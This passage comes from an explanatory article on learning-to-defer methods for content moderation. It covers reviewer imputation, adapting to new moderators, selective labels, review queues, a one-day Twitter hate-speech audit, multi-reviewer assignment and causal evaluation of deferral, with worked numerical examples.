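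Hemmer and colleagues used their X-ray test to check whether imputation affected groups of patients unequally, compared with training on all the radiologist's decisions. Imputation reduced the accuracy gap between men and women for two of the three deferral methods, but it increased the differences between age groups for all three, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. They found no evidence of a systematic increase in bias, but they recommend monitoring fairness wherever a platform uses such a system, and the results for age support that advice.

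### When the reviewer changes

Every method so far must learn a new reviewer almost from scratch. *Learning to Defer to a Population* describes a deferral rule that takes a small set of the current reviewer's past decisions as an extra input, so it can adapt to someone new without retraining. However, training such a rule requires many decisions from many reviewers.

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) combine this idea with imputation in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*. They train one error model for a group of reviewers. To predict whether a particular reviewer will be right about a new image, the model compares the image with examples of that reviewer's decisions and gives the most relevant ones more weight. The platform can use the model's predictions to fill in every reviewer's missing decisions and then train the adaptable deferral rule.

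The tests used ten simulated reviewers, half of them new to the system at test time. Each reviewer always labelled most of the classes correctly and the rest incorrectly. With 100 decisions per reviewer on CIFAR-10, the classifier and reviewer together were about 89 per cent accurate, against 76.3 per cent for the classifier alone and about 82 per cent for the average reviewer. A version that did not adapt to the individual reviewer reached 85.8 per cent, about 3 points lower. Ramgolam and colleagues report that even 50 decisions per reviewer closed most of the gap to a system trained on every reviewer's true decisions.

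The experiments deliberately used a weak classifier, because a strong one would have left few images to defer. When the reviewers knew only two of the ten classes, the adaptable team did worse than the classifier alone, by 0.9 or 3.6 points depending on the version. The method also needs a clean set of examples, in which the reviewer is consistently right or consistently wrong on each kind of image. Few moderators are likely to be that consistent. A platform with only one reviewer at a time would also have to build the group from the records of earlier reviewers.

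A new moderator may also differ from all the previous ones. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* reports that existing adaptable methods can perform poorly then, because they learn shortcuts tied to particular classes. For example, a rule trained on moderators who were all weak on slang might keep sending legal threats to a new moderator who judges slang well but legal threats poorly.

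## What live moderation changes: selective labels, delay and reviewer capacity

The training methods described so far learn from a fixed set of posts. In that setting, the reviewer has judged all of the posts or a random sample of them, the same reviewer will judge the posts deferred later, and each decision arrives immediately. On a live platform, reviewers mostly see the posts that the software sends them, they return their decisions after a delay, and the reviewers on duty change.

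### Labels only for the posts that reach a reviewer

Once a deferral rule is running, the platform gets reviewer decisions only on the posts it defers. The resulting data are *selectively labelled*, and retraining on them can preserve a mistake. For example, if the classifier labels a new coded insult harmless with high confidence, the deferral rule leaves every post containing it to the classifier. No reviewer sees those posts, so the new training data contain no decisions that would correct the error.

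Selective deferral can also bias estimates of the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose the reviewer would get 95 per cent of all gaming posts right, but the rejector defers only the most ambiguous ones, of which the reviewer gets 80 per cent right. A platform that applied the 80 per cent figure to all gaming posts would underestimate the reviewer's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

Live decisions also tend to lack an independent reference label. Meta has said that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology, so the decision serves as the label. In the joint loss, the reviewer's decision m would then equal the label y on every reviewed post, and the reviewer would appear to be always right, with q(x) = 1 everywhere. If there is also no penalty for deferring, the optimal rule defers every post. A platform needs a second opinion on some of the reviewed posts to learn where its reviewer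 is weak.

The system can correct the sampling by also sending a small random share of the kept posts to review. If it sends one in 100, each review decision on those posts counts 100 times in training.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds random choices into the deferral rule. With a small probability, the algorithm picks at random among all the labels and all the reviewers on duty. Otherwise, it takes the option with the highest score. It gets feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of extra errors compared with the best fixed linear rule grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T posts. The bound on extra errors per post therefore halves each time the number of posts grows eightfold.

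This fits moderation imperfectly because a random label would sometimes leave a threat online, and when the classifier decides on a post without the reviewer, the platform usually doesn't find out whether the decision was right. Using randomness only to select extra posts for review would ease both problems but take more of the reviewer's time.

### When one review delays another

A queueing model of moderation shows how waiting changes the problem. Posts arrive one at a time, and each has a type, such as "text" or "video". The platform provisionally keeps or removes each new post and decides whether to queue it for review. It also picks which waiting post a reviewer takes next. The provisional decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post. Each post has a lifetime, after which nobody looks at it.

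The system loss assumes that the classifier's label on a deferred post never takes effect. Here, the label applies while the post waits for review, so delay reduces the advantage of joint training just as a reviewer's absence does. In the earlier queue of 100 posts, joint training loses its advantage if deferred posts receive more than about 47 per cent of their views before review. If posts get most of their views in the first hour, a one-hour delay could remove the advantage.

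The loss in this model has three parts. Of the "bring matches" posts, 30 per cent are threats. Each post has a lifetime of 400 hours, and every hour of a wrong decision adds 1 to the loss. Keeping all of these posts gives an average loss of 0.3 per post per hour, and removing all of them gives 0.7.

*Idiosyncrasy loss* comes from posts that nobody reviews. Because individual posts differ from the average of their type, even the better blanket decision, keeping them all, leads to an average loss of 0.3 × 400 = 120 per post.

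*Classification loss* is the extra cost if the platform misjudges the type. Removing all these posts would cost 280 each, 160 more than keeping them.

*Delay loss* comes from posts that are waiting for a review. A post that waits ten hours costs 0.3 × 10 = 3.

Sending more posts to review reduces the first loss and increases the third. An algorithm called BACID balances the two when the platform already knows how harmful each type is. Write r for the hourly cost of the better blanket decision, ℓ for the lifetime and Q for the number of posts of the same type already waiting. BACID sends a new post to review if

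β · r · ℓ ≥ Q

where β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime. With four types and lifetimes of 400 hours, β is 1/40. A "bring matches" post joins the queue if no more than three like it are waiting, since 120/40 = 3. For a type that is harmful 95 times out of 100, r is only 0.05 and β · r · ℓ is 0.5, so a post joins only if none are waiting. When a reviewer is free, BACID picks the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed, and sends the reviewer its oldest post.

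The queue length works like the cost per review, c, in the earlier deferral rule, but it rises when reviewers fall behind and drops when they catch up. A fixed limit on the share of posts deferred does not adjust to the backlog.

The theory compares each policy with a benchmark that has the same review capacity but no waiting. Suppose one post arrives every hour and a review takes two hours on average. Reviewing nothing wastes the capacity. Trying to review everything makes the queue grow by about one post every two hours, until posts' lifetimes end before a reviewer gets to them. For both policies, the excess loss per hour grows in proportion to a post's lifetime. BACID's grows at most with the square root of the lifetime, and in some settings no deterministic policy with fixed rules can improve on that rate.

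One simulation ran for 500,000 periods, alternating between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000. BACID's excess loss stayed close to zero. The alternatives did much worse, including one that adjusted to the arrival rates and the number of reviewers but not to the queue.

### Reviewing posts in order to learn from them

If the platform doesn't know how harmful each type of post is, it has to learn from reviews. A common approach is optimism, which here means choosing posts for review based on the highest plausible benefit of reviewing them. This can fail badly. In one example, 50 per cent of text posts and 95 per cent of videos are harmful. Videos have much shorter lifetimes, so reviewing a text post prevents more harm even under the most optimistic estimate for videos. The text queue is always longer, and reviewers never reach a video. With no data on videos, the platform estimates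 their average harm as zero and keeps them all.

In this example, reviewing one video would also improve the decision on every later video. The rule gives no weight to that benefit, so it goes wrong even though each choice is sensible for the post at hand.

An extended version, OLBACID, adds a second queue with room for one post, which reviewers always take first. A post goes there if the platform cannot yet tell whether its type does more harm than good, meaning that the confidence interval for the type's average harm extends beyond a small margin on both sides of zero. Every review narrows the interval. With the settings used in a simulation of this example, about 110 reviewed videos are enough to tell whether videos do more harm than good. In the simulation, the platform using OLBACID learned early on that videos were harmful, while the purely optimistic version reviewed none in 100,000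 periods.

The guaranteed limit on these priority reviews grows only with the logarithm of time, but it can be very high for a type whose harmful and harmless posts almost balance. Like the active labelling algorithm described earlier, OLBACID chooses posts for the information their labels provide, but it targets possible mistakes by the classifier rather than by the reviewer.

A third version estimates harm from a post's features, so reviewing one post also informs the estimates for similar posts. In experiments based on online comment datasets, this version misclassified substantially fewer posts than the usual fixed risk thresholds.

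All three versions improve on the reject option by making the penalty for deferring depend on the queue. But they assume that reviewers are always right, so they cannot learn that a reviewer misreads a dialect, and none of these experiments combines them with a jointly trained classifier. They show that a deferral rule trained on a fixed dataset leaves out two things a platform has to manage, the wait for review and the collection of new labels.

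### One day of Twitter

The datasets in earlier sections contain far more hate speech than ordinary traffic does. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) took a sample of 540,000 from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's policy at the time. On average across languages, 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful, compared with 5.8 per cent in the Davidson collection.

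That difference affects what share of the posts a classifier flags are hateful. If a classifier catches 95 per cent of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, 54 per cent of the posts it flags would be hateful on data like Davidson's, but only 5 per cent would be on ordinary traffic.

Because hateful tweets are rare, it is also hard to learn about the reviewer. A random sample of 1,000 reviewer-labelled tweets would contain about three hateful ones, too few to show what kinds of hate speech the reviewer misses. Finding 100 by random sampling would take about 34,500 decisions. Choosing tweets that are likely to be hateful would find them faster, but the platform would again have selectively labelled data.

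Tonneau and colleagues tested the most widely used open-source classifiers for each language, along with the commercial Perspective API and GPT-5.1, which received instructions but no training examples. None had both high *precision* (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) and high *recall* (the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags). GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision. Many false alarms were abusive tweets that did not target a protected group, and these made up 38 per cent of the 0.5 per cent of tweets with the highest hate scores. Others quoted hate speech without endorsing it, as the user in the first example did when she repeated the abuse she had received.

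The scores were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2 per cent. On a platform with a million posts a day and the same rates, a team that read the 32,000 highest-scoring posts each day would find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in every 22 it read.

### What the reviewers could have prevented

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a review team. They ranked tweets by combining each one's hate score with its engagement (likes, replies and shares) in the first ten minutes, and moderators worked down the list from the top. Each tweet needed judgments from three moderators, and each moderator judged 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day. That works out to about 267 fully reviewed tweets per moderator per day, so reviewing the 32,000 posts in the example above in one day would take 120 moderators.

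The number of moderators came from the company's 2023 filing, scaled to the share of manual decisions that concerned hate speech. At that staffing level, review prevented 24.5 per cent of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. The reduction was meaningful in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained practically unmoderated.

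These results depend on assumptions about how the moderators work. If one moderator read each tweet instead of three, the same team could read three times as many tweets but would make more mistakes. The simulation also assumes that moderators review tweets shortly after posting and recognise the hateful ones they read. Based on the audit's cost estimates, preventing 80 per cent of the exposure in English would cost about 1.3 per cent of Twitter's annual revenue.

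This pipeline ranks posts by how likely they are to be hateful and how many people react to them, while a deferral rule ranks them by how much more likely the reviewer is than the classifier to be right. The pipeline therefore tests neither learning to defer nor joint training. An open threat that the classifier labels hateful with 99 per cent confidence goes to the top of the pipeline's list, but it belongs near the bottom of a deferral rule's list because the classifier can handle it alone.

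For most posts the two lists may still look alike. If a post's chance s of being hateful is below one half, the classifier's best label is "not hateful" and its chance of error is s, so ranking by predicted hate is the same as ranking by the classifier's uncertainty. The lists differ for posts above one half, and wherever the reviewer is much better at some posts than at others. The audit has no record of how well individual Twitter moderators judged different kinds of tweets, so it cannot show how much a platform would gain from accounting for those differences. The system loss could also weight each error by engagement.

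### Newer models

GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, October 2026) reports an evaluation that includes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. It also covers "decision models", which take a question and a fixed set of answers and return a score for each answer, such as Jev, from the company TypeSafe, and Decider, which has only two billion parameters. None of these four models had task-specific training.

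The table gives *macro-F1* in per cent. F1 combines precision and recall for one label, and macro-F1 averages it over "hateful" and "not hateful". Dynamic contains texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, and MHS contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter.

| | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful share of test texts | 55 | 24 | 31 | 69 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.7 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 97.6 |
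| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.8 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 97.4 |
| Jev | 82.6 | 69.1 | 73.8 | 96.0 |
| Decider | 58.6 | 80.1 | 67.7 | 73.0 |

GPT-6 Sol scores close to perfect on HateCheck's constructed test cases, but 29 points lower on real comments. The small Decider scored highest on those comments among models used without training. Part of the difficulty is that each dataset defines hate speech differently. Giving the models a dataset's definition changed up to 28 per cent of a model's predictions, but it significantly improved agreement with the annotators about as often as it reduced it.

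These scores do not apply to live traffic, because between a quarter and two thirds of the test texts are hateful, far more than on Twitter. Of the posts the hypothetical classifier flags, about 5 per cent would be hateful on Twitter, compared with about 98 per cent on HateCheck. The audit's tweets would be a better test for the new models.

### A pool of reviewers

The annotators in the Twitter audit had training and a detailed policy, yet their agreement was only moderate (0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Moderators will differ too, and a platform that treats them as one reviewer loses information about who is good at what.

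A platform might have two moderators, Ana and Ben. Ana is right on 95 per cent of gaming posts and 60 per cent of posts in a certain dialect, and Ben's figures are reversed. If posts go to whoever is free, human review is right 77.5 per cent of the time on both kinds, so a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time should keep everything. If the platform can send each post to the moderator who is better at that kind, the classifier should defer everything, and errors drop from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If Ana leaves, the gaming posts should go back to the classifier, because Ben is right on only 60 per cent of them.

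Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, train a classifier together with a function that chooses among several people. For each post, the function gives the classifier and every reviewer a weight between 0 and 1. With two labels, the team's answer is "harmful" if the weighted votes for that label add up to more than one half. If the classifier has a weight of 0.3 and is 90 per cent sure that a post is harmful, it contributes 0.27. If Ben has a weight of 0.1 and agrees, the total is 0.37. The post then stays up unless Ana, who has a weight of 0.6, also finds it harmful.

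This system can combine several opinions on a post, unlike the single-reviewer model, in which one party decides alone. The joint loss adds the team's error to the classifier's own error on every post, with adjustable weights, so training still penalizes the classifier's mistakes on posts that others will decide.

To test this on real people, Keswani and colleagues collected new crowdsourced labels for the Davidson tweets and recorded which worker gave each one. Most public datasets drop that information after the majority vote, so they can't be used to learn an individual annotator's strengths. They report that their method beat the alternatives they tried on these labels. Two other versions, which aim for similar error rates across groups, reduced the disparity between dialects. Crowdworkers make real human mistakes, unlike the simulated reviewers in most tests, but they may behave differently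 from moderators on a shift.

### Unequal errors and limited hours

Suppose a platform considers a missed threat 20 times as bad as a wrongly removed joke. If a post has a 10 per cent chance of being a threat, keeping it has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and removing it has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The classifier should therefore remove the post, although it is probably harmless, and should remove any other post whose chance of being a threat is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

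A reviewer who misses 10 per cent of threats and wrongly removes 5 per cent of innocent posts would bring the cost down to

0.1 × 20 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.245

The review saves 0.655. With equal costs, it would save only 0.045, because the classifier would keep the post at an expected cost of 0.1 and the reviewer's expected cost would be 0.055. Unequal costs can therefore change which posts are worth reviewing. They also require more data, because the platform needs the reviewer's two error rates instead of a single accuracy q(x).

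*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system designed for these conditions. An ordinary classifier estimates the label, and a second model estimates the chance that a given reviewer will be right about a given case. The second model takes the reviewer's identity as an input, so it can learn from data in which only one person judged each case, as in most moderation records. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, minimizing expected cost within the reviewers' available hours.

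Assigning a batch of posts together can save more than assigning them one at a time, because the best reviewer for one post may be more useful on another. Suppose Ana and Ben have time for one post each. On the first post, Ana would save 0.6 and Ben 0.5. On the second, Ana would save 0.5 and Ben 0.1. If Ana takes the first post because she is better at it, Ben takes the second and they save 0.7 in total. If they swap posts, they save 1.0.

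The platform can enter reviewers' new working hours for every batch without retraining. This is one reason why Alves and colleagues train the parts separately. They consider joint training unsuitable for real applications because a jointly trained classifier does badly when reviewers are missing. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, their method, DeCCaF, reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average. The tests did not include content moderation, and they don't show how much of the reduction came from separate training and how much from the solver.

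### Measuring what deferral achieves

After some months, a platform will want to know how much the reviews have improved its decisions. The team's overall accuracy doesn't show this, because the classifier might have done just as well on the deferred posts. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2024) analyzes deferral as if it were a medical treatment. Each post has two possible outcomes, one if the classifier decides and one if the reviewer does, and the effect of deferring is the difference between them.

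If the platform can run its classifier on deferred posts without acting on the result, it sees both. The effect on one post is

1{m = y} − 1{h(x) = y}

The gain from deferring a post is 1 if only the reviewer is right, −1 if only the classifier is right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 posts went to the reviewer, who was right on 900, while the classifier would have been right on 780 of them. Deferral then raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on those posts and 2.4 points overall.

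This measure can overstate the reviewer's contribution when the classifier is jointly trained. In the queue of 100 posts, the joint team defers the gaming posts. The reviewer gets 95 per cent of them right and the joint classifier only 50 per cent, so the measured effect is 45 points. But the joint classifier does badly on these posts because it was trained to ignore them. The classifier from staged training gets them all right, so deferring them to the reviewer instead would lower accuracy on them by 5 points. A platform that wants to know whether it needs reviewers should therefore also run a classifier trained for full automation.

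Sometimes only one decision is visible for each post. An outside auditor may not get the classifier's output for deferred posts, or a platform may have added a classifier to a process that people used to handle alone. In these cases, Palomba and colleagues use a *regression discontinuity*. The rejector gives each post a score and defers it if the score reaches a cut-off. Posts just below the cut-off, which the classifier decides, are nearly the same as posts just above it, which the reviewer decides. A jump in accuracy at the cut-off is therefore the effect of deferring, provided the accuracy of both the classifier and the reviewer would otherwise change smoothly there.

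If the classifier is right on 84 per cent of posts just below the cut-off and the reviewer is right on 91 per cent just above it, reviewing a post near the cut-off prevents 0.07 errors on average. With 500 posts on each side, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. This estimate applies only near the cut-off, and the benefit could be very different for posts with high scores. The estimate is still useful for deciding how many reviewers to employ, because a small change in capacity would move posts near the cut-off between the classifier and the reviewer.

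Both methods need reference labels, so the platform has to pay independent annotators to label a sample of the posts. The second method only needs a sample from around the cut-off.

They also assume that the outcome for one post doesn't depend on which other posts go to review. This is false in a busy queue, where an extra review may prevent 0.07 errors but leave a real threat online ten minutes longer. To account for the harm from such delays, a platform could choose the cut-off at random for each shift and compare the total harm from all posts between shifts.
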